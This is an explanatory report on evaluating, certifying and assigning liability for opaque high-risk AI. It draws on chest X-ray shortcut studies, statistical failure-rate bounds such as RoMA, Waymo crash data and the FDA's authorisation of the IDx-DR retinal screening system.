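# Evaluating, certifying and assigning liability for high-risk AI that cannot be explained

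## What makes an AI system unexplainable, and what regulators and courts must decide

An AI system is opaque if nobody can trace its individual outputs to reasons that a person can check, even with full access to its code and parameters. Hospitals use such systems to read scans, and carmakers use them to steer. Both uses are high-risk, meaning that an error can seriously harm someone's health, safety or rights. The European Union's AI Act also defines "high-risk" as a legal category and attaches duties to it.

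Most of these systems are neural networks, programs that turn an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output by passing it through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers used in that arithmetic, called weights. It adjusts them over many thousands of examples until the outputs mostly match the known answers. Regulators must decide whether a hospital or a driver may use the trained system, and courts must decide who pays when it injures someone.

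### Secrecy, lack of expertise, and the network itself

People call a system a "black box" for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. One reason is that the maker keeps the system's workings secret. In 2005 the voting-machine company Diebold refused to obey a North Carolina law that required manufacturers to deposit their source code with a state-approved agent. After a series of court battles, it left the state rather than reveal the code, as *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, call this deliberate opacity. They advise courts not to take trade-secret claims at face value, since the secrecy that keeps out competitors can also hide bias and poor work. Rivals can buy most products and take them apart, which limits how long a secret lasts. This is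 harder with a system that issues decisions about individuals, because the results are spread across many people and often only the operator can see which were right. A court or legislature can still remedy secrecy by ordering disclosure, if necessary to an examiner bound by confidentiality.

Other systems are opaque only to some of the people who examine them. A judge or a hospital's purchasing committee may have all of a system's code but be unable to read it, which the researcher Jenna Burrell called technical illiteracy. *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, cites Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, as saying that many regulatory agencies lack both the authority to demand data, code and models and the technical ability to audit them. Legislators can grant that authority, and agencies can acquire most of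 the technical ability with enough funding.

Neither disclosure nor hiring removes the opacity that comes from how a network learns. Its behaviour depends on millions of learned weights, or trillions in the largest models, rather than on rules that someone wrote. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish two kinds of opacity. A system is opaque in practice if it has too many connections for anyone to follow, and opaque in principle if no human is in a position to understand it at all. They hold that virtually every system trained on large datasets is opaque in both ways.

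Cofone and Strandburg think people exaggerate the problem. They point out that the maker chose the type of model, and that one that is easier to understand often performs nearly as well. Even if the model is inscrutable, the maker can disclose what data it was trained on, what it was designed to do and how often it errs. These disclosures help a regulator judge the system as a whole, but they don't tell a patient why the system passed over her scan.

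### A network that reads chest X-rays

A small experiment shows why having a model's weights settles so little. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect five conditions in chest X-rays, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and effusion (fluid around the lungs). They drew on 93,203 images from PadChest, a public collection, and used a common type of network whose standard version has about 8.0 million weights, according to Lucid's *DenseNet-121*.

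The network takes in each image as a grid of 512 by 512 points, reduces it to 1,024 numbers through layers of multiplication and addition, and uses those numbers to compute a score for each condition. Anyone who has the weights can repeat the calculation and get the same score, but all they will see is an enormous list of multiplications, none of them labelled as fluid, rib or heart.

The researchers had trained the networks themselves and had full access to them, but they still had to run experiments to find out what the scores depended on. They trained some networks on whole X-rays and others on X-rays with the lungs blanked out or with everything but the lungs blanked out, cutting along either the lungs' outline or a rectangle around them. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a random image with the condition above a random image without it; 0.5 is guessing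 and 1 is perfect. For effusion, every version had an AUC between 0.85 and 0.93 on images cut the same way as its training images, including the versions trained on X-rays without lungs. A simple formula that used only the patient's year of birth, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.72, so the networks were using more than those three facts from what remained of the images. For all five conditions, the networks trained on whole images did better on X-rays with the lungs removed than on the lungs alone.

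A radiology resident with five years' experience then read 75 of the images. Those with the key region blanked out contained 35 instances of disease, and the resident found 2, one of them an enlarged heart that was still visible. The test was small and had only one reader, who also struggled with whole images because context such as the direction of the X-ray was missing. Even so, the gap suggests that the networks relied on something radiologists do not use.

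The usual next step is a post-hoc explanation, which a second method produces after the fact. Sourget and colleagues used SHAP, which covers patches of an image, records how the score changes and colours the patches that mattered. In one case of an enlarged heart, it picked out a pacemaker. The pacemaker is a shortcut, a clue that accompanies the disease in the training data without causing it, and a doctor can at least recognise it as one. (In a study led by Dartmouth Health, shortcuts let a network seem to tell from knee X-rays whether a patient drank beer.) On X-rays without lungs, SHAP coloured patches near the edge of the picture for no reason the researchers could see.

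A heat map can also mislead when it highlights the right area. When the team ran a similar experiment on photographs of the retina, SHAP marked the optic disc, where doctors look for glaucoma. Further tests suggested that the network might have been responding to the disc's size, which alone is not a sign of the disease. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns of an "illusion of interpretability" in cancer scans, where heat maps can highlight surgical staples and pen marks and doctors may infer a mechanism from them.

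The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same difficulty in far larger general-purpose models: researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output. This may change. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argues that people can now understand most neurons, the small units that make up a network. In one early image network, almost none of the last layer's neurons made sense; after ordinary improvements to the design, 99 to 100 percent did. Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis, and others doubt it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, put the share of a top model's workings that anyone yet understands at under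 0.01 percent. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic has shifted its interpretability team from the long-term aim of fully understanding networks toward nearer-term safety work. If Cammarata is right, experts may learn to read a network's parts, but a court would still have to work out how thousands of those parts together produced one output.

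### Evaluation, certification and liability

Evaluation means gathering evidence, through tests, trials or records of use, about how well a system works and on whom. For a diagnostic tool the basic measures are sensitivity, the share of people with a condition whom the tool flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the tool clears. Both can be measured without explaining how the tool reaches its results. Both can also change when the patients change, so evaluators want external validation, a test on data from places or people the developer did not use. When Sourget and colleagues tried their whole-image networks on another collection of chest X-rays, the AUC was only 0.72 for effusion and 0.56, close to guessing, for pneumothorax (air in the space around the lung). Nobody can work out beforehand which new scanner or patient group will cause such a drop in an opaque system,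 so the evaluator has to test for it, and the results hold only for the operating conditions tested.

Certification is the formal decision, by an authority or an accredited body, that a system meets set requirements. It involves settling whether the measured performance is good enough, and who gets to decide that. Buyers cannot simply decide for themselves because, as Cofone and Strandburg explain, many AI systems are what economists call credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Governments have long dealt with that problem through drug approvals and professional licences. But no test can determine how many missed cases are acceptable, and Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, warns that this kind of regulation can make policy decisions look like technical ones.

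The decision takes three main forms:

- **Approval before sale.** A public authority examines the evidence, and the product stays off the market until the authority agrees. The United States treats new drugs and the riskiest medical devices this way. For vehicles in Europe the procedure is type approval: an authority certifies a model or a component, and the maker may then build as many copies as it likes.
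- **Self-certification.** The maker declares that its product meets the rules and starts selling. The authority checks only afterwards, by testing products from the market, investigating complaints and pressing for recalls. American car regulation works like this, so the evidence sits with the maker unless the regulator asks for it.
- **Conformity assessment.** Under this EU procedure the law lays down general requirements, and technical standards usually supply the detail. For many products the maker does the checking; for riskier ones an independent body must take part. The maker then puts the CE mark on the product and may sell it across the Union.

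Regulators add post-market monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing performance and incident data once a product is in use. Monitoring matters more for opaque systems, because a rare failure that tests did not trigger and nobody could have predicted from the design will first appear after deployment.

Liability rules determine who pays for an individual injury and what the victim must prove, which certification does not settle. Kaminski observes that risk regulation typically assumes people will adopt a technology despite its harms, and that it is not usually designed to compensate the people harmed by the technology. The version lawmakers mostly apply to AI also lacks the feedback of injury law, in which each successful claim gives the maker a reason to fix the product.

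### One injury and what the victim must prove

Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to sort chest X-rays so that radiologists read the urgent ones first. A woman comes in with a pneumothorax. The network gives her X-ray a low urgency score, the image waits two days, and by the time a radiologist opens it she has suffered lasting damage. The details of her claim would vary by country, but the main legal routes are much the same.

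She can sue in negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. She might sue the hospital for relying on the tool without trying it on its own patients, or the maker for testing it on too few people. Either way, she has to show what a careful person in the defendant's place would have foreseen and done. Both sides can use the system's opacity in their arguments. The maker can say that nobody could have known this kind of image would get a low score. She can answer that everyone knew the system was unpredictable, and Wood and Rebera agree that using such a system may itself be negligent where users can foresee the danger. Her best evidence is probably about conduct, such as a skipped trial or an ignored complaint, because she can prove that without examining how the network works.

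Under strict product liability, the maker pays for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless, so the patient must prove a defect but not fault. American law recognises defects of manufacture, design and warning, while under European law a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, which would be difficult to show because her hospital's copy of the software is identical to all the others. A design defect is more promising but harder to prove. One missed case is weak evidence, since a tool with a sensitivity of 95 percent misses one sick patient in twenty even when it works as described. Many American courts also expect the victim to identify a safer alternative design. She could propose a retrained network, but it might catch her case and miss somebody else's. She could also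 propose a more legible model, and Cofone and Strandburg's point that such models often perform nearly as well would support her. A warning defect is the easiest of the three to prove, because documents would show whether the maker told hospitals which patients and machines it had left out of its tests.

Under either route she must also prove that the defect or careless act caused the low score, and that the low score caused her injury. The second step calls for ordinary medical evidence about whether earlier treatment would have saved her lung. Opacity affects the first step. An expert could run her X-ray through the network again with parts of it covered, as Sourget and colleagues did, and might learn which parts changed the score. That may not reveal why they changed it, or whether better training would have led to a different result. The expert also needs the version of the network that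 produced the score, and makers may retrain a system within weeks.

The burden of proof normally lies with the person who sues, so what she cannot show counts against her. In American and English civil courts, she has to show that each element of her claim is more likely than not true; many continental courts require a firmer conviction. If an element depends on why the score was low and neither side can explain it, she loses on that element, even though the maker built the system and holds the records. Some legislatures have responded with rebuttable presumptions, which are facts that a court takes as true until the other side disproves them.

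### Why medicine and driving

Medicine and driving are the test cases because both had strong regulators and established injury law before AI arrived. The United States has set federal safety standards for cars since the 1960s and has required review of many medical devices before sale since 1976; European countries have approved vehicle types under common rules since 1970. Courts had decided malpractice suits and crash claims for far longer. A simple absence of law is therefore less likely to be the cause when an opaque system creates problems in these fields. People can also count the harms, such as crashes and missed diagnoses. Kaminski finds that risk regulation works best on such problems and less well on harms that are hard to quantify.

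## A proposal to certify from test statistics alone

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose certifying opaque AI systems based on how often they make errors, which a regulator can measure without knowing why the errors occur. They object that laws such as the EU's AI Act require systems to be accurate and robust without stating what failure rate is low enough or how to measure it.

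Under the proposal, a public authority first sets the highest acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of inputs it covers, ε, such as a certain amount of glare or sensor noise. The developer then uses statistical tools to compute an upper bound on the system's failure rate within that range, and the system passes if the bound is no higher than δ. The test doesn't require access to the model's internals, so an outside body could repeat it on a product whose maker keeps the weights secret. The idea comes from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours.

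### The cost of counting failures

The simplest way to check a failure rate is to run the system many times and count. Suppose it fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that one result does not change the odds of the next. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. After a clean run, the tester looks for the largest p that is still believable. By convention this is the p that would produce such a run 5 percent of the time:

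(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the 95 percent upper bound on p is about 3/n. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 clean trials. If the true rate were above 1 in 10,000, a clean run of this length would happen less than one time in twenty.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 47,000 trials to make the same claim. Even a system that fails on average only once in 100,000 trials, ten times better than required, has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in the first 30,000.

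To meet aviation's limit of one failure in a billion, a system would have to complete three billion test trials without a failure. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, therefore ruled out simply counting failures and looked for a way to estimate the probability of rare failures from a small sample.

### How RoMA and gRoMA work

RoMA, short for Robustness Measurement and Assessment, starts from one image. It makes perhaps a thousand copies, changes the pixels of each at random by no more than a set amount, and runs them through the network. For each copy, it records the highest score the network gives any wrong label. A copy counts as a failure if that score passes a threshold, which Levy and Katz set at 60 percent.

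When failures are rare, few or none of the copies will pass the threshold, so RoMA fits a normal (bell-shaped) curve to the recorded scores and calculates how much of the curve lies beyond the threshold. In one worked example, the wrong-label scores averaged 49.9 percent with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. The threshold was about 1.7 standard deviations above the average. Roughly 4 percent of a normal curve lies beyond that point, so the image's robustness score was about 96 percent.

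This only works if the scores follow a normal curve, and usually they don't. In Levy and Katz's main test, the scores fit the curve for 1,282 of 10,000 images. For the rest, RoMA rescales the scores with a standard formula, the Box-Cox transformation, and checks again. If they still don't fit, it reports that it could not make a measurement. RoMA produced a result for 82 percent of the images in one experiment and 90 percent in another.

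RoMA's score describes the surroundings of a single image. To cover a whole category, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, ran it on a hundred images of each kind of object and averaged the scores. They added a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. The ten categories scored between 99.52 and 99.91 percent, with the margin set at 5 percentage points, but the same network's ordinary test accuracy was 93.7 percent. gRoMA skips any image that the network gets wrong before noise is added, and measures only how often noise spoils a correct answer. Levy and Perl keep this exclusion in their example of an emergency braking system, so a pedestrian whom the network misses in clear view would not count towards the certified rate.

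The best evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025), which compares it with a method that computes the exact failure rate by dividing up all the possible inputs. On six small networks, the two methods agreed to within one percentage point. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, RoMA took under 16 minutes, but its estimates could not be checked because the exact method had not finished after 24 hours. In a further test on sentences with typing errors, the scores did not fit a normal curve, so RoMA's guarantee did not apply, but its estimate of 94.44 percent was still close to the exact figure of 94.61 percent.

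However, the six small networks failed between 10.6 and 95 percent of the time. An error of one percentage point matters little at those rates, but it is ten million times the aviation limit. A thousand samples can show whether a bell curve fits near its middle, but they contain almost no information about its one-in-a-billion tail.

Levy and Perl apply that aviation limit to the braking system. The authority would divide it into budgets for glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, each weighted by how often the condition occurs. Levy and Perl present this as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate. They note that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate in advance how many images are needed, but they don't give the number. In the inequality's usual form, a margin of one in a billion at 99 percent confidence requires about two quintillion images (2 followed by 18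 zeros), unless the tester assumes that the scores hardly vary. The units also don't match, since the limit is per hour and RoMA's result is per image. At present the tools are better suited to comparing networks and finding weak spots than to certifying very low failure rates.

### Road deaths

*Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND, applied the arithmetic of tests without failures to driverless cars. The United States then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate shows that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. To show that the cars were 20 percent safer, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the fleet would have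 to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release, and called for simulation, pilot projects and rules that change as evidence comes in.

These distances now look more achievable. Waymo, the American robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. But it drove most of those miles while carrying passengers, so the total could not have been used to decide whether to allow the cars on the road.

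Researchers have shortened the test by counting less serious crashes. A test without crashes has to cover enough miles that human drivers would have had about three, and that distance is shorter for more common kinds of crash. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, 3.9 million clean miles would be enough for injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Over the 5.4 million miles Waymo's cars drove in Atlanta, human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Waymo's cars had none, but luck alone would produce that result 30 percent of the time. Human drivers would also have had about 35 crashes with any injury, going by Waymo's published rates, while Waymo's cars had about 5, a difference too large to be due to chance. Insurance claims accumulate faster still. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026)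 cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injury than the general driving population.

Inferring fewer deaths from fewer injuries requires the further assumption that the two fall together. Waymo's data give some reason for caution. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 percent below the human rate, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48 percent below it. If the mix of crashes changes, the number of deaths per injury may change too.

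Simulation is another shortcut, because a computer can run many virtual cars at once and present dangerous situations far more often than real roads do. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly a thousand times the human rate. They also found dangerous situations that nobody had known the system could not handle. Testers can quickly expose a system this poor, but to prove a good one safe they also have to show that the simulated streets resemble real ones in every respect that affects the network. If the system is opaque, they may not know which respects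 those are.

### Dependence, drift and updates

The 3/n rule holds only for independent trials. Suppose a tester runs 30,000 images of pedestrians, made up of 300 video frames from each of 100 street scenes. If the network either detects the pedestrian in every frame of a scene or misses her in all of them, the tester has only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3 percent instead of 0.01 percent. RoMA's noisy copies have the same weakness, since testing a thousand versions of one photograph mainly shows how the network handles that photograph. Kalra and Paddock's formula likewise treats each mile as a separate trial, although cars with the same software share its faults. Testers can correct for this by counting scenes or patients instead of frames, but they then need to collect many more of them.

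Levy and Perl also accept that the certified rate no longer holds if the system is used outside ε. They suggest a monitor that would bring a car to a safe stop when conditions leave the certified range. Such a monitor could probably detect heavy snow. It is less clear what a monitor would have detected in Sourget and colleagues' experiment, where chest X-ray networks did worse on a second collection of chest X-rays. Levy and Perl acknowledge that even within the certified range, random sampling can miss a narrow group of inputs on which the system fails badly, in which case the authority would certify an unsafe product.

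Updates raise a separate difficulty, because test results apply only to the version tested. Retraining can remove old faults but also add new ones. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after every material update. They point out that the test is automated and needs only fresh samples. This works for image tests that take minutes, but not for tests that require many miles of driving. Waymo is on the sixth generation of its system, and if each generation had to start its mileage again, the newest would always have the shortest record. The Dutch approval of Tesla's driver-assistance system also relied on test mileage, which raises the question of whether that mileage still counts after an update.

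When retesting is cheap, developers also get more chances to pass by luck. A version whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of a run with no failures. If a developer submits fourteen such versions, each tested on a fresh sample, there is a better than even chance that at least one will pass. Levy and Perl expect developers to retrain after a failure and try again, so the authority would have to count the attempts and demand more evidence as the number grows.

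### What crash tests have and networks lack

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025), which Perl co-authored, appeared fifteen months before the certification proposal and rejects the comparison with other regulated products altogether. It argues that safety tests work because a theory connects the tested case to untested ones. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h will also protect them at 30, because force equals mass times acceleration and a slower car decelerates less. Doctors rely on similar reasoning when they scale a dose from a drug trial to a patient's body weight. Deep learning has no such theory, so a network that passes a hard test may still fail an easier one.

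The example is a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. A regulator tests it with a list of tricky requests in which, by accident, every dangerous request contains the word "help" and no safe one does. A model that refuses any request containing "help" gets a perfect score. It may then answer a blunt request for bomb-making instructions that doesn't contain the word, even though that request should be easier to recognise as dangerous than any on the list.

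Stanovsky and colleagues propose two tiers of regulation that depend on how a model is used, regardless of its test results. Where a malfunction would be too serious, as they think it would be in medical devices or border control, the law should ban autonomous AI and require a human to approve each decision and take responsibility for it. Where society can tolerate the risk, as in games or spam filters, the AI should carry a warning label like those on cigarettes, and users should decide for themselves whether to use it.

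Their argument is sound against extending a result from one condition to another, but a random sample requires no such extension. Pollsters can estimate a vote without knowing why people vote as they do. If a tester drew 30,000 requests at random from what children actually ask the toy, the 3/n bound would hold even for the model that looks for "help", though only for requests of that kind, in those proportions. Levy and Perl's proposal can therefore meet the objection if the test inputs come from real use. RoMA's default of uniform random noise does not meet it, because real glare and dirt on a lens are not uniform random noise. Stanovsky and colleagues also argue that developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes end up fitting the quirks of the test, even when its contents are secret. Fresh samples would reduce that problem, but testers would have to collect them every time.

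Another common reply is that states license human drivers without any theory of how their brains work. Stanovsky and colleagues answer that punishment deters people but cannot reform a machine. They are right about the machine, but courts can still make its manufacturer pay.

The two-tier remedy also has problems. Human approval protects patients only if the human catches the errors, and Levy and Perl observe that people who supervise fast automated systems catch few errors and tend to defer to the machine. Stanovsky and colleagues also worry that supervisors might approve decisions without checking them. If a regulator placed driving in the upper tier, the rule would take Waymo's cars off the road no matter how few people they injured.

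### Who sets the acceptable rate

Statistics cannot determine δ. Levy and Perl compare it to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will accept in exchange for faster travel. They want public deliberation before any authority sets δ, and say that no major jurisdiction has yet done this for AI. Separating the two stages, as they propose, would at least make the choice visible, which partly answers Kaminski's worry about policy decisions that look technical.

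Even the standard "as safe as a human driver" requires choosing which drivers to compare against. Kalra and Paddock used the average for all American drivers, including drunk ones, and alcohol plays a part in about 41 percent of fatal crashes. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* cites an estimate by Koopman, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, that unimpaired drivers go perhaps 200 million miles between deaths. Using that benchmark more than doubles the required death-free distance, to 600 million miles.

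A strict limit can also lead to deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* points out that cars in wide use cover more miles and improve faster. But RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that crashes by an unready technology could provoke a backlash that ends the industry. Meanwhile, companies decide for themselves when to deploy. Waymo, for example, reviews its system against published acceptance criteria before deploying it.

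An overall limit can also hide a much higher failure rate in one group. If a diagnostic tool fails 1 in 100 patients in a group that makes up 1 percent of all patients, and never fails anyone else, its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. Levy and Katz found that noise made their network misjudge cats more than four times as often as trucks. They suggested separate limits by category, such as a stricter limit for stop signs than for parking signs in a car's network. Each limit would need its own sample. Levy and Perl leave fairness between groups to other rules.

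Levy and Perl suggest in one sentence that courts could use a certified failure rate as a benchmark, as accepted risk levels are used in aviation and pharmaceuticals, and leave the consequences for liability to later work. In the case of the woman whose X-ray showed a collapsed lung but went unread for two days, the maker could argue that its network met the rate the authority had accepted. Her expert could rerun the test on the same version with the same δ and ε. If the network failed, she would have evidence of a defect without having to explain her own score. If it passed, she would still not know why her X-ray got a low score, and the court would still have to decide who pays for the errors the authority had agreed to tolerate.

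## Retinal screening without a doctor

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine to give a diagnostic result without a doctor also reading the image. Its maker, IDx (now Digital Diagnostics), now sells it as LumineticsCore. The system looks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that causes more than 24,000 Americans to lose vision each year. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) note in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* that treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. IDx wanted to reach the rest at their family doctor's practice, where there may be nobody who can interpret a retinal image. The FDA relied on measured error rates, as in Levy and Perl's proposal, but these came from patients rather than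 from artificially altered images.

### From the camera to a referral

A staff member at the practice takes two pictures of each eye with a specified model of camera. The operator needs four hours of training and no experience of eye photography. One picture is centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the macula, the area of sharpest vision. The practice's computer sends the pictures to the company's server, where one algorithm checks whether they are sharp, well lit and correctly framed. If they aren't, the operator tries again, widening the pupils with drops if necessary. A second algorithm then returns one of two results within seconds. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, one result is to refer the patient to an eye care professional and the other is to screen again in 12 months.

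IDx-DR has separate detectors for the known signs of the disease, including microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels), haemorrhages and fatty deposits called exudates. Most of the detectors are neural networks trained on more than a million patches of retinal images. Another trained algorithm combines their outputs into a single result. Sourget and colleagues' chest X-ray networks, by contrast, went straight from pixels to a score. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that relying on these signs of retinal disease lowers the risk of racial bias, because doctors have known them for over a century and they look the same in every ethnic group.

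The design makes the system less opaque, since an expert with access to the detectors could compare what each one marked with the photograph. It also helped the researchers interpret an odd trial result, that the system gave fewer false alarms in people over 65. They suggested that younger retinas often have a shiny surface layer that can look like exudates. But the detectors and the step that combines them still depend on learned weights. The practice sees only the final result, and IDx does not publish the code.

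### The trial

Between January and July 2017, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care practices across the United States. None had a diagnosis of retinopathy or reported symptoms such as persistent blurred vision. Partway through, the researchers began seeking out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to get enough cases of the disease. IDx, which Abràmoff founded, paid for the trial, and the FDA advised on its design. An outside contractor locked the software before the trial began and denied the company access to the system and the results until it ended.

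After the AI examination, professional photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes and a scan showing the retina in cross-section. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without knowing the AI's result. A patient counted as having the disease if either eye had more than mild retinopathy or a swollen macula. This standard was more demanding than the one in an earlier laboratory test, where experts graded the same pictures that the software analysed. An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97 percent in that test.

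The researchers could compare results for 819 patients, of whom 198 had the disease. The published percentages include a statistical adjustment, so they differ slightly from the raw counts.

| Measure | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval | Raw count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | 173 of 198 |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | 556 of 621 |
| Patients with gradable images | none in the main analysis | 96.1% | 94.6–97.3% | 819 of 852 |

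Both estimates beat the targets, which the researchers had discussed with the FDA in advance. The formal statistical test was easier to pass because it only required the data to rule out a sensitivity below 75 percent and a specificity below 77.5 percent. With only 198 cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be 82 percent, below the target.

The 25 missed cases were mostly less advanced. The system caught 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed a threat to their sight, and 47 of the 51 whose photographs or cross-section scans did. In earlier studies of other patients, ophthalmologists who examined patients directly found between 33 and 73 percent of cases, judged by the same grading scale.

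The sensitivity figure excludes 33 patients for whom the system could not produce a result, ten of whom had the disease. If those ten counted as missed, sensitivity would fall to 83 percent, though under the instructions practices should retest or refer such patients. Another 40 patients had no usable grade from Wisconsin. Abràmoff and colleagues calculate that sensitivity would have been 80.7 percent even if the AI had been wrong about all of them.

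The evidence on race is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race on accuracy, but only 12 of the 819 patients they analyzed were Asian. Black patients made up 28 percent of those 819 and 47 percent of the 73 patients whose results the researchers could not use. The paper reports no significant racial difference between the two groups, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

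### The De Novo route

De Novo is the FDA's route for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no equivalent on the market. IDx applied on 12 January 2018, and the FDA granted the request three months later, creating a category called "retinal diagnostic software device" with its own requirements, known as special controls. Later products of the same type can use the quicker 510(k) route by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. IDx-DR version 2.3 used this route, according to the FDA's *IDx-DR v2.3* (2022).

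The FDA's decision summary, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *IDx-DR*, sets out the special controls. The maker must supply:

- a full technical description of the software, including its algorithms, and an analysis of what could go wrong;
- clinical results under the expected conditions of use, with confidence intervals, and without treating several images of one patient as independent unless it can justify doing so;
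- evidence of how much results vary between operators and cameras (IDx put 24 people through the examination ten times each, and 23 got the same result every time a result was possible);
- a tested training programme for operators;
- a protocol that fixes which software changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness;
- labelling that gives the system's accuracy and warns that it screens for no other disease.

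None of these requires a reason for an individual result. The FDA did say that the software could analyse the features that matter to a retina specialist, and that IDx would keep future improvements within a "consistent medically relevant framework". That may have made the decision easier, but the formal case was based on the trial.

The FDA considered a missed case the main danger, but reasoned that a later screening could catch it because the disease progresses slowly, and that some patients would see an eye specialist every year anyway. The annual visits are a doubtful safeguard, because IDx built the system for people who skip them. Those skipped visits also make the warning about other diseases important. In the trial, six people with an enlarged hollow in the optic disc, a possible sign of glaucoma, received a negative result. These results weren't errors, since the system wasn't designed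 to detect glaucoma, but a patient could easily take one to mean that her eyes were healthy.

### Use since 2018

According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have used the system. Competitors have followed, and makers still produce much of the evidence on accuracy. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of a rival system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. Some of the paper's authors work for the maker of AEYE-DS. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* explains that Digital Diagnostics had to run another trial, at eight practices in 2023, for a version that uses a cheaper handheld camera and one picture per eye. The new camera captured less of the retina with less contrast, so the 2017 results could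 not be assumed to apply to it.

In a larger test, Heydon and colleagues ran the EyeArt system on 30,405 consecutive screening episodes from England's national screening programme. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that EyeArt had a sensitivity of 95.7 percent for disease that needed referral. That figure isn't directly comparable with IDx-DR's 87 percent, because the reference for EyeArt came from the English programme's own graders, without the wider photographs and scans used by Wisconsin.

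The best evidence on uptake is ACCESS, a randomised trial by Wolf and colleagues of 164 people with diabetes aged 8 to 21. Everyone assigned to an AI examination at the clinic completed it, while only 22 percent of those referred to an eye specialist went. However, 9 of the 25 patients with an abnormal AI result did not go on to see a specialist. An accurate result does not help a patient who needs treatment but never gets it, and accuracy trials do not measure how often this happens.

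### What the maker's promise covers

A family doctor who cannot read a retinal image cannot catch the system's mistakes, so it is hard to justify holding that doctor liable for them. IDx publicly accepted responsibility for the system's diagnostic errors. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes this as an exceptional contractual arrangement. The American Medical Association, the largest organisation of US doctors, adopted a similar position in 2019. It holds that developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and must accept it through insurance and in their contracts with users.

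The value of the promise depends on the contract. A promise about diagnostic errors would normally cover a wrong result if the practice used the system as labelled. It probably wouldn't help a practice that used the wrong camera or forgot to pass on a referral. A patient could also still sue her doctor, who would then have to recover the money from the maker or its insurer.

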